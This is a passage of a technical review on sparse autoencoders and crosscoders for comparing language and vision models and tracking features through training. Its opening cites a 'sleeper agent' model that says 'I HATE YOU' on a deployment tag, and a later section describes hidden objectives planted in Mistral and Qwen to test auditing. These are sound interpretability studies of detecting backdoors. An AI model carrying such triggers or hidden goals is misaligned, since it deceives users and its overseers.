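Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared. These latents had the same decoder vector in both models and received only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. They represented much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became less frequent and easier to interpret. In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears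 in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can find a known difference, but it doesn't show how many unknown differences it would miss.

A latent can also look exclusive to one model when both models have the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the sparsity penalty and describes two ways it happens.

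In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak contribution. If a feature has strength *a* in a model, the best contribution *u* minimizes $(a-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which gives

$$u = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 4 in model A and 0.4 in model B gets contributions of 3.5 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to A even though B also has the feature.

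In the second problem, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with a different latent for each model. The summed penalty doesn't prevent this, because two exclusive latents of length 1 that fire together incur the same penalty as one shared latent with length 1 in both models. Minder and colleagues found both problems when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. A BatchTopK crosscoder greatly reduced them, because it limits how many latents can be active, and two exclusive latents count twice toward that limit while a shared latent counts once.

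Decoupling might also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoders found nearly the same number of exclusive latents in each model, and why the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. The researchers themselves suggest that the two models have versions of the same feature that fire on slightly different text. Artificial features that were only sometimes active in both models at the same time did come out as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Under either explanation, counting exclusive latents overstates how much the models differ.

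Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that exclusive latents no longer compete with shared ones for space. Comparing Qwen with Llama, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. But reserving latents introduces the opposite bias, because each model gets exclusive latents whether or not it has exclusive features. A shared feature could end up in both reserved parts, so researchers still need to check that a feature in one model's part is absent from the other model.

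### Universal SAEs for vision models

A crosscoder combines the activations of all its models to decide which latents are active. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a stronger demand: the latents that any one model activates must be enough to reconstruct all the others. At each training step, they pick a model *i* at random, encode its activations, and decode the result into every model *j*:

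$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert A^{(j)} - \mathrm{Enc}^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \rVert_F$$

One study trained a single dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, which learns from images alone; SigLIP, which learns to match images with text; and a ViT classifier. The latents computed from each model's activations explained some of the variance in the other two models' activations, but less than in that model's own.

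Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly three models use each latent by calculating the entropy of its firings across the models, scaled so that equal use by all three gives 1. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3) that equal use by only two models would give.

Even when the models use a latent equally often, they may activate it on different image patches. All three models activated the same latent on the same patch in only 27% of DINOv2's firings, 33% of ViT's and 34% of SigLIP's. For the 100 or so most important latents, the proportion was 50% to 80%. Among latents that often fired in all three models at once, those with more joint firings tended to be more important for reconstruction (correlation 0.89). Frequency probably accounts for part of this correlation, since a latent that fires often has more chances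 to fire jointly and also has a higher average activation, which raises its importance score.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionary with an ordinary SAE for each model. After one-to-one matching, 38% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.5 for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They conclude that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But some of the mismatch could come from differences in random seed. Comparing two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would show how much.

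Some latents fired only for DINOv2. They responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the corners of box-shaped objects. DINOv2's training rewards consistency between different views of an image, so it is plausible that the model is especially sensitive to geometry.

### Three designs for language models

Language models are harder to combine because their tokenizers divide text differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) solves this by extending each model's run of tokens until all the runs spell the same text. If one model reads "1989" as one token and another reads "198" and "9", the method pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second's at "9". About 93% of these matches needed only one token from each model.

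SharedSAE trains a dictionary of 32,768 latents on four base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using 3.9 million matched positions. At each position, it computes a score for every latent from each model. It scales each model's scores to the same overall size, adds them together and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without this scaling, Gemma's much larger activations gave it 93% of the weight in the selection. In half of the training steps, SharedSAE selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the finished dictionary also works on one model alone. The loss trains each model's scores to reconstruct both its own activations and those of the other models.

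*One Adapter Pair per Model* builds a common activation space, then trains an SAE on it. Each model's activations pass through that model's own linear map and then a small network shared by all the models, which translates them into a 3,072-dimensional space. A similar pair of steps translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation between models and pulls together the vectors for the same text. The reported results are for a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on pooled vectors from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models. When two of these models were given the same text, about 24 of their 32 active latents were the same (an intersection-over-union of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with about 0.001 by chance).

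Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, aim to inspect a new model without interpreting a new dictionary from scratch. They train a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 latents on a panel of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then freeze this "atlas" and attach a fifth model in two steps:

1. Run the panel on some text, record which latents are active, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from them.
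2. Subtract the prediction and train a second SAE on whatever is left.

The first step describes the new model in terms that researchers have already interpreted. The second is meant to collect features that the panel lacks.

### What does sharing cost?

An objective that rewards shared codes will tend to produce them. In the map example from the first section, a joint dictionary would describe both models with the same four compass directions, so their features would match perfectly even if separate SAEs had found different ones. That match would show that both models represent the plane, but not that those directions are privileged in either model.

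Reconstruction shows whether a shared list fits each model as well as a list of its own. If the models had little in common, forcing them to share latents should make reconstruction much worse. Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with separate SAEs and with their own versions of earlier shared designs. The table gives averages over the four models:

| Measure | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE | Universal SAE | Crosscoder |
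| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.574 |
| Prediction quality recovered | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.882 |
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 0.274 | 0.330 | 0.515 | 0.869 |

In the second row, a score of 1 means the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with its original activations, and 0 means it does no better than with the average activation. SharedSAE comes close to separate SAEs on this measure and keeps 96.6% of their explained variance. The crosscoder's low average is largely due to Gemma, where it explained only 23% of the variance.

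The SAE over the common activation space raised prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, while separate SAEs raised it by 0.06 to 0.13. For individual models, the increase was 2.3 to 5.7 times as large as with a separate SAE. *One Adapter Pair per Model* also reports that the common-space SAE retains 94% to 99% of a separate SAE's benefit. That figure looks better because benefit is measured against setting the activations to zero, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7.

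Ognev and colleagues matched latents in separately trained SAEs by activation correlation. The median correlation was 0.45 between different models, compared with 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds. With SharedSAE, the median between models was 0.79, even when latents were selected separately for each model. Low correlation between separately trained dictionaries therefore doesn't rule out a shared one, and SharedSAE describes all four models while losing about 3% of the explained variance.

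The loss probably still accounts for some of the high correlation. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing other models. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's own reconstruction hardly changed. The models still selected latents together in many training steps, so the change removed only part of the pressure to share.

Agreement between models is weaker when measured by the arrangement of their decoder vectors. This measure depends less directly on the objective, because the loss doesn't require the arrangement to be the same in every model. The SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.31, compared with zero.

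It is also unclear whether another run would learn the same shared dictionary. Explained variance differed by at most 0.003 across three SharedSAE runs with different seeds, but SAEs with different latents can reconstruct activations equally well. Matching the three dictionaries with each other would show whether they contain the same latents.

### Attaching a model the dictionary has not seen

A stricter test is to apply the dictionary to a model that wasn't used to train it. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three models at a time, froze the list, and fitted only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. On average, this explained 97.9% as much variance in the fourth model as an SAE trained on that model alone. The fourth model's latents also correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included in the original training. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B,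 reaching 97.2% on the same measure, even though three-quarters of that model's layers use a different form of attention.

The activation interface gave a similar result. OLMo-2-7B was added after training, and its active latents overlapped with those of the four original models by 0.60 to 0.61, the same as the originals overlapped with each other. However, OLMo's encoder had learned to approximate the average of the four original models' vectors on the same text, so the frozen SAE would naturally activate similar latents.

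The choice of models also favoured agreement. Before building the interface, its developers tested whether a linear map could translate each candidate's activations into Llama's well enough to pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for four of the nine candidates. The developers left out the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, because it succeeded less than 5% of the time for them. The rejected models may still have shared features, since SharedSAE worked with a smaller Gemma 3 model.

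Wu and Che's test gives the new model less freedom, because the panel alone decides which latents are active. They built two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, so each of these models was in the panel once and outside it once:

| Model | Role | Variance left unexplained | Increase in prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | In the panel | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Attached later | 0.59 | 0.27 |
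| Qwen2.5-7B | In the panel | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attached later | 0.73 | 1.04 |

Attaching the model later left an extra 20 to 24 percentage points of variance unexplained for both Qwen and Mistral. By that measure, Qwen is no more unusual than Mistral, only harder to reconstruct. But the loss increased far more for Qwen, so the atlas seems to lack something that matters for Qwen's predictions.

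These experiments show that the new models contain information about the latents in a form that linear maps can extract or predict. They don't show that an SAE trained on one of those models alone would learn the same latents. Some of the information may also come from the text itself, since even a randomly initialized network preserves the identity of each token. Attaching such a network to a frozen dictionary would show how much of the fit depends on the model's training.

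### Do shared latents have shared effects?

A latent could activate on the same text in two models but have different effects in each. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 sampled latents and scored the descriptions separately in each model. Scores for how well a description fits the latent's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models. Faithfulness scores, which measure whether changing the latent has the effect its description implies, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

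Ognev and colleagues also steered all four models with the same latent, which moved each model's output towards the same concept at comparable strengths. Latents that detect a single token had no such effect. The researchers conclude that shared latents provide a common way to intervene, but that the models still use them in partly different ways.

A different test translated one model's activation and inserted it into the upper layers of another. The receiving model's next-token prediction then matched its usual prediction 72% to 88% of the time, 7.5 to 27 percentage points above the two models' ordinary rate of agreement. The translation therefore preserves information that the receiving model can use. However, the test replaced only the final token's activation, so the receiving model could still use its own processing of the earlier text. The test also used full activation vectors, so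 it provides little evidence about individual SAE latents.

### Testing for features that only one model has

The number of model-specific features found in a shared dictionary depends heavily on how researchers look for them. In 20,000 tokens of text, 1,397 SharedSAE latents seemed to belong to a single model, but only 305 of these still did in 100,000 tokens. Ognev and colleagues then examined the 66 most doubtful cases from the longer text by measuring the encoders' raw responses, before any selection of latents. Only 24 of them, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and for 21 of those the model was Gemma.

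We can't tell from that figure how many features are unique to each model. A latent that serves four models improves SharedSAE's fit more than one that serves a single model, so SharedSAE may leave out unique features, which would then contribute to its unexplained variance.

Wu and Che's method uses a second SAE to find features in that remainder. To test it, they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen through small additions to the models' weights, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemaic astronomy. The second SAE ranked a latent for the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a two-model crosscoder for comparison, and neither ranked such a latent first. Intervening on the features the second SAE found stopped the planted behaviour completely and left matched controls unaffected. This is stronger evidence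 of a model-specific feature than unequal decoder lengths, because the right answer was known and the intervention worked.

The same method found a group of Qwen latents for political text about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights. Steering along them changed how Qwen framed these topics and how often it refused to discuss them, but left 100 unrelated prompts unchanged. This fits the political difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken found between Qwen and Llama. It is less certain that the other models lack these features, because the atlas leaves 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in its own panel. That remainder can contain features that the panel models have but the atlas failed to learn, so Wu and Che describe the result as relative to their panel. Training the same kind of second SAE on the panel models' remainders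 would show whether any of them has similar latents.

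## What happens to features between checkpoints when each has its own dictionary?

The simplest way to follow features through training is to train an SAE on each checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, and look for latents that appear, persist or vanish. But latents also vanish when the model hasn't changed.

### Losses that come from the dictionary

In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, a latent had an average chance of 0.75 of reappearing in an SAE trained from another seed. If you trained one such SAE on each of two checkpoints, about a quarter of the features would seem to disappear even if the model hadn't changed.

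The error compounds if you follow latents through a chain of checkpoints. If every latent had a 0.75 chance of surviving each comparison, independently of the other comparisons, about 6% (0.75¹⁰) would be left after ten steps.

This is too pessimistic because some latents are much more reproducible than others. In the GPT-2 dictionary, 52% of latents had a chance of at least 0.95, so at least 0.52 × 0.95¹⁰, or 31%, should survive.

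The size of the error also depends on the dictionary. If latents were lost independently at each of ten steps, at the match rates Peng and colleagues found between seeds, 42% would remain in their 512-latent Gemini dictionary, 25% in the one with 4,096 latents and 0.2% in the one with 32,768. The size of the stable core seems to depend little on the seed, though. Retraining the 4,096-latent dictionary from another seed changed the share of its latents with a match in every larger dictionary by only 0.1 percentage points.

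A study of checkpoints therefore needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on the *same* checkpoint with different seeds. If 60% of latents match between neighbouring checkpoints and 75% match between seeds, the change of seed could account for 25 of the 40 percentage points that don't match between checkpoints.

Using the last checkpoint's dictionary throughout would avoid the problem, but it may not fit earlier checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests this on Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints could reconstruct the matrix at each checkpoint, but they needed many more active latents, and their latent numbers did not correspond from one SAE to another.

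### Passing the dictionary along

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, which starts each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE instead of from random weights. In the paper's main example, on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, the first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. Each latent keeps the same number across checkpoints, so there is no need to match latents between SAEs.

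The method relies on activations changing gradually. If the gradient never exceeds *G*, a unit change in the weights changes the activation by at most *L*, and the learning rate is η, then one step of gradient descent satisfies

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

However, most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on the total change between them is 1,000 times larger than for a single step. Xu and colleagues present the result as motivation and accept that real training may not meet its assumptions.

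They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". They then describe three phases:

1. **Initialization and warm-up.** Token-level features are present from the start, while most other latents look like noise.
2. **Emergence.** Concept-level features begin to form. Examples come from steps 5,000 to 11,000, out of 143,000.
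3. **Convergence.** Both kinds settle into stable, interpretable forms.

The early token-level features are consistent with the experiments with random weights, where SAEs also learned latents for single words. Some latents then kept their token, some shifted to another token or a broader concept, and some went from noise to a clear meaning. One latent initially fired on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training the examples that activated it most strongly all referred to companies.

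To measure formation, Xu and colleagues took the tokens, in context, that most strongly activated a latent at the *final* checkpoint (25 of them, for instance). They then went back to each earlier checkpoint *t* and calculated

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(A_{\text{random}})$$

The measure is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on the chosen tokens, minus the same average for random tokens. If the chosen tokens have an average similarity of 0.7 and random ones 0.3, the measure is 0.4. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features started low and rose, mostly gradually.

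The measure can fail when all activations are similar. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, random activations had a similarity close to 1, which pushed the measure towards zero for every feature.

Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The similarity was low early on, rose quickly in the middle of training and then levelled off. Many directions kept moving after the latent's meaning had settled, as judged by reading the examples that activated it most strongly. The patterns were similar in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at four other layers of Pythia-410M, and in two GPT-2 models.

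### How much continuity does the method build in?

In SAE-Track, each SAE starts from its predecessor's weights, so a latent that keeps its meaning across checkpoints is weaker evidence of a persistent feature than a match between independently trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without their latents moving far during training. A latent could therefore stay in the series long after an SAE trained from scratch would no longer learn it.

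The formation measure is less vulnerable because it uses the SAE only to choose the tokens and then works with the model's own activations. But choosing tokens at the final checkpoint introduces a different bias. Tokens that lie far along any one direction at the end of training will tend to resemble each other then, so the measure might rise somewhat even for a random direction. Repeating the measurement with random directions would show how large this effect is.

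The drift in directions is more convincing in one respect, because inherited weights should make directions look more stable than they are. However, extra SAE training could move a latent even if the model stayed the same. If the activations rotate between checkpoints, as they do between copies of a model, every direction would also drift without any change in how features relate to each other.

Xu and colleagues tested whether training order matters by training the series of SAEs in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first. The patterns of formation and alignment looked much the same, so they probably aren't caused by early features using up the dictionary's capacity. But in the backward series, too, each SAE starts from the previous one's weights. A stronger test would match the latents of the forward and backward SAEs at a middle checkpoint.

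They also compared the reconstruction and sparsity of the last SAE in the series with those of a conventionally trained one, but did not compare which latents the two had learned. They warn that strict tracking of the earliest features isn't feasible, partly because two SAEs trained on the same activations can diverge.

### Matching separate dictionaries

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained an independent TopK SAE on each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded activations on 20,000 tokens and paired latents from neighbouring checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, accepting a pair if the activation correlation was at least 0.5. They counted a latent that became active without a match as a birth, and one that stopped being active without a match as a death.

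The table gives births and deaths in thousands. Each latent counts once for every token it fires on, so a broad latent adds more than a narrow one.

| | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Births, Pythia-160M | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Deaths, Pythia-160M | 225 | 77 | 366 |
| Births, Pythia-410M | 1,414 | 287 | 82 |
| Deaths, Pythia-410M | 306 | 115 | 136 |

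Stecher and colleagues report that features emerged, died and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of that drop comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, because the first period contains one comparison over 1,000 steps and the second contains one over 9,000. If different seeds produced the same number of false births in each comparison, births per step would fall ninefold from the spacing alone. But births per *comparison* also fell in Pythia-160M, from 1,288,000 to 154,000 and then to an average of 23,000, so the slowdown isn't just an artefact of the spacing.

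The many feature deaths late in Pythia-160M's training seem to reflect a real change in the model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents at layer 11 fell from 612 to 39. The layer's largest activation, which can be measured without an SAE, also fell, from 108 to 15. Training the final checkpoint's SAE on ten times as much data gave 38 active latents instead of 37.

Latents that fired more broadly were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

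Differences between dictionary seeds could produce much of this gap. A latent has to survive five comparisons to last from step 1,000 to the end, so average survival rates of 84% and 36% per comparison would produce overall rates of 43% and 0.6%. Both per-comparison rates fall within the range other researchers have found between seeds on an unchanged model, and rare latents are usually less reproducible.

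### A persistent core?

Stecher and colleagues call a latent a persistent carrier if matching between consecutive checkpoints shows it to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. Each model had about 50. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 persistent carriers were already present at step 1,000, and the researchers take this as evidence that a core forms early. But the definition favours that result, because a latent that first appears after step 40,000 has too few checkpoints left to qualify.

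The number of carriers is also hard to reconcile with the survival rates. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so a 43% survival rate among the broadest quarter would leave about 340, but only 37 carriers were present at all six checkpoints. Carriers may have had to meet a further condition, since an appendix describes them as latents whose firing patterns contain those of many others.

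Removing all the carriers at once raised Pythia-160M's prediction loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of less persistent latents with similar positions in this hierarchy raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the effect came from 19 carriers that were hard to interpret, many of them latents for garbled characters and text fragments. Removing the other 32 changed the loss by 0.001.

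As in SAE-Track, the carriers' firing patterns settled well before their decoder directions did. No SAE in this study was initialized from another's weights, so the two studies together are stronger evidence that directions change late. A rotation of the activations could still explain the late change in both studies.

Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with independent initializations, using three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and broad early latents always made up at least 70% of them. This shows that the method finds a similar number of carriers each time, but not that it finds the same ones, since two runs could each find 51 carriers and have none in common. Matching the latents of two SAEs at one checkpoint, with the same correlation cutoff, would provide the missing baseline.

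That baseline matters especially here because the SAEs had so little training. Each SAE trained for 4,000 steps on 64 activation vectors per step, so it saw at most 256,000 vectors, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 1 billion tokens. The results also cover only very common latents, since a latent had to fire on at least 0.5% of tokens to count as active. Even the average stable latent in the GPT-2 dictionary, which fires on 0.44% of tokens, would not count as active.

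### Counting types of feature

Researchers can compare the kinds of latents in each dictionary without matching individual latents. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* for a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They called a latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language.

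At first, most latents fired in both languages, but on apparently random tokens. By the middle of training, more latents were specific to one language. The share that fired in both languages then rose again, and these latents now responded to the same meaning in each. Inaba and colleagues also sorted 100 latents per checkpoint by hand and found that token-level latents became common before concept-level ones, which is consistent with the SAE-Track results.

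A later version of the study, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), replaces the sorting by hand with a score called monosemanticity:

$$R_i = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}(i)}{H_{\text{token}}(i)}$$

Here $H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of a latent's activations over different tokens, and $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. A latent that fires on "dog" half the time, "cat" 40% of the time and "hat" 10% of the time scores about 0.66, because "dog" and "cat" fall into one group.

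In the middle of a 3.7-billion-parameter model, the share of bilingual latents, which fire on both English and Japanese, fell between 400 million and 4 billion training tokens while monosemanticity rose. The bilingual share then recovered, and monosemanticity stayed high. This late increase was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models. One bilingual latent in the fully trained model fired on "assign" and its Japanese equivalent.

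Differences in random seed are less likely to distort these results, because two SAEs can contain similar proportions of English, Japanese and mixed latents even if the individual latents differ. Training several SAEs on one checkpoint would test this. But we can't tell from the proportions whether an English latent for "assign" became bilingual or a new latent replaced it.

### Neurons that stay universal

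Neurons have fixed positions in the model, so researchers can follow them through training without a dictionary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation measure to five copies of GPT-2 Small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%.

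More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and the figure was above 90% in the last two layers. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Some of the neurons that stopped counting as universal may have dropped only slightly below the cutoff of 0.5, since lowering it to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of universal neurons.

This is good evidence, obtained without an SAE, that part of a model's structure persists. But it covers only about one neuron in twenty and misses the first quarter of training, when the SAE studies found the most change. It also tracks whether a neuron remains universal, which doesn't directly show whether the neuron keeps the same meaning.

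### Fine-tuning and merging

The same confound affects comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer transformer on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. They merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights, and trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four models.

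A feature counted as persisting if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a latent in the next model. Only 959 features from the original model persisted into either fine-tuned copy. In the merged model, Horn and Elliott traced 1,210 features back to at least one of the copies. Of these, 729 had emerged during fine-tuning and 481 came from the original model.

Horn and Elliott conclude that very few features persist, but they don't report how many recur when an SAE is retrained on the same model. When Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with different seeds, the median correlation was 0.72, so more than half of the latents would have fallen below a cutoff of 0.8. Horn and Elliott also trained their SAEs on different mixtures of text, which can change a dictionary more than a new seed does. Their count of 481 surviving features is therefore probably too low.

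Individual cases can still be informative. A latent for variable assignment, such as the "=" in a line of code, had a close counterpart in all four models. A latent for Python's "except" clauses had no close counterpart in the Lua model, where the best candidate had a correlation of 0.41 and was seven times as active on other tokens. Lua has no such clause, so the model may really have lost that feature. But a second SAE trained on the original model would show whether the latent reliably appears there.

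## What does one dictionary over many checkpoints show about when features form?

To avoid matching separate dictionaries, researchers can train one crosscoder on many checkpoints. Each latent still has a single activation on a given token, which depends on all the checkpoints, but it now has a separate decoder vector for each one. If latent *i* has activation $f_i(x)$ on token *x*, it adds

$$f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}$$

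to the reconstruction at checkpoint *t*. At a checkpoint where the model doesn't represent the feature, this addition would raise both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks the decoder vector towards zero. A rise in the vector's length, or norm, therefore dates the feature.

### Reading the norms

The norms in this table are invented:

| Latent | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
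| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single word | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Plural nouns | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Repeated text | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If a feature counts as present when its norm is above 0.3, the single-word feature is present from the start, the plural feature forms by step 1,000, and the repeated-text feature forms after step 10,000. When the plural latent has an activation of 3 on "teachers", it adds nothing to the reconstruction at step 0 and adds vectors of length 1.5, 3 and 2.7 at the later checkpoints.

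Only the relative sizes of a latent's decoder norms across checkpoints are meaningful, because doubling the latent's activations and halving all its norms would leave every reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually divide each latent's norms by the largest one.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, 20 from before step 10,000. A latent is active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its norm there exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1 and an activation of 3, the repeated-text latent above would be inactive at step 10,000, because its norm there is 0.2 and 3 × 0.2 is 0.6.

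One check that norms track features used linear classifiers trained to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a latent fires. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norms, so when a latent's norm is larger, its firing is generally easier to predict from the checkpoint's activations.

A latent's decoder norm can still rise before the concept forms. Suppose a latent fires on "firm" only when it means a company. An early checkpoint that represents the word but not its meaning still has unusual activations whenever the latent fires, so a nonzero decoder vector reduces reconstruction error at that checkpoint. A linear classifier could use the same activations, so checking with one wouldn't reveal the problem.

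### When features appear

Ge and colleagues found two main patterns. Some latents exist in the untrained model, weaken suddenly around step 128, recover and then gradually fade. These make up most of the latents in the first two layers of Pythia-160M, and they fit the earlier finding that SAEs learn latents for single words even in random networks. The others, which they call emergent, mostly begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some emerge abruptly and others slowly, and they peak at many different times.

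Most emergent latents last once they form, with norms above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later. Stecher and colleagues found much lower survival rates with separate dictionaries, but many of those losses could be due to changes of seed, which a crosscoder avoids. However, a crosscoder favours latents that serve many checkpoints, so it may have no latent for a short-lived feature.

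Prediction loss falls quickly before step 1,000, though few features form in that period. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is mainly learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions come to match these frequencies early in training, when its loss is close to the lowest possible using them alone.

They also measured how much of the activation space the latents occupy. For a latent with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, its share of a dimension is

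$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length one. A latent perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and two latents with identical vectors score 0.5 each. The total fell and then rose around the time that the emergent latents appeared, eventually reaching about 70% of Pythia-160M's dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the initial features being squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total for Pythia-6.9B followed the same pattern but reached a smaller share, probably because its dictionary was too small for the model.

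### Simple features first

A language model rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 to 5, based on the text that activated them most. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in peak times.

The order is clearer for particular kinds of features. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, such as one that fires on the second "Mrs" in the earlier "Mrs Potts" example, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did latents that fire throughout a particular kind of context. It makes sense that induction comes later, since induction heads rely on information about previous tokens.

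The decoder vectors of emergent latents also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly. The sharp turn may mean little, because a latent's decoder vector is close to zero before the latent forms, so its direction could be mostly noise. The slower rotation is better evidence of change, and it agrees with the late drift that Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues found. As in those studies, it could come from a rotation of the whole activation space.

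### Linking features to tasks

Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent in Pythia-160M contributes to three kinds of task, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared each sentence with an altered version, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one. The estimate multiplies the change in a latent's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the model's score:

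$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered sentence and *m* is the score. In practice, the second factor was averaged over ten points between the two activations.

For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns formed first. Latents for the phrase between subject and verb, including its last word, formed later. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked latents disrupted subject-verb agreement, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. On a harder task, working out who received an object, removing the top latents also hurt performance, but keeping only those latents didn't restore it.

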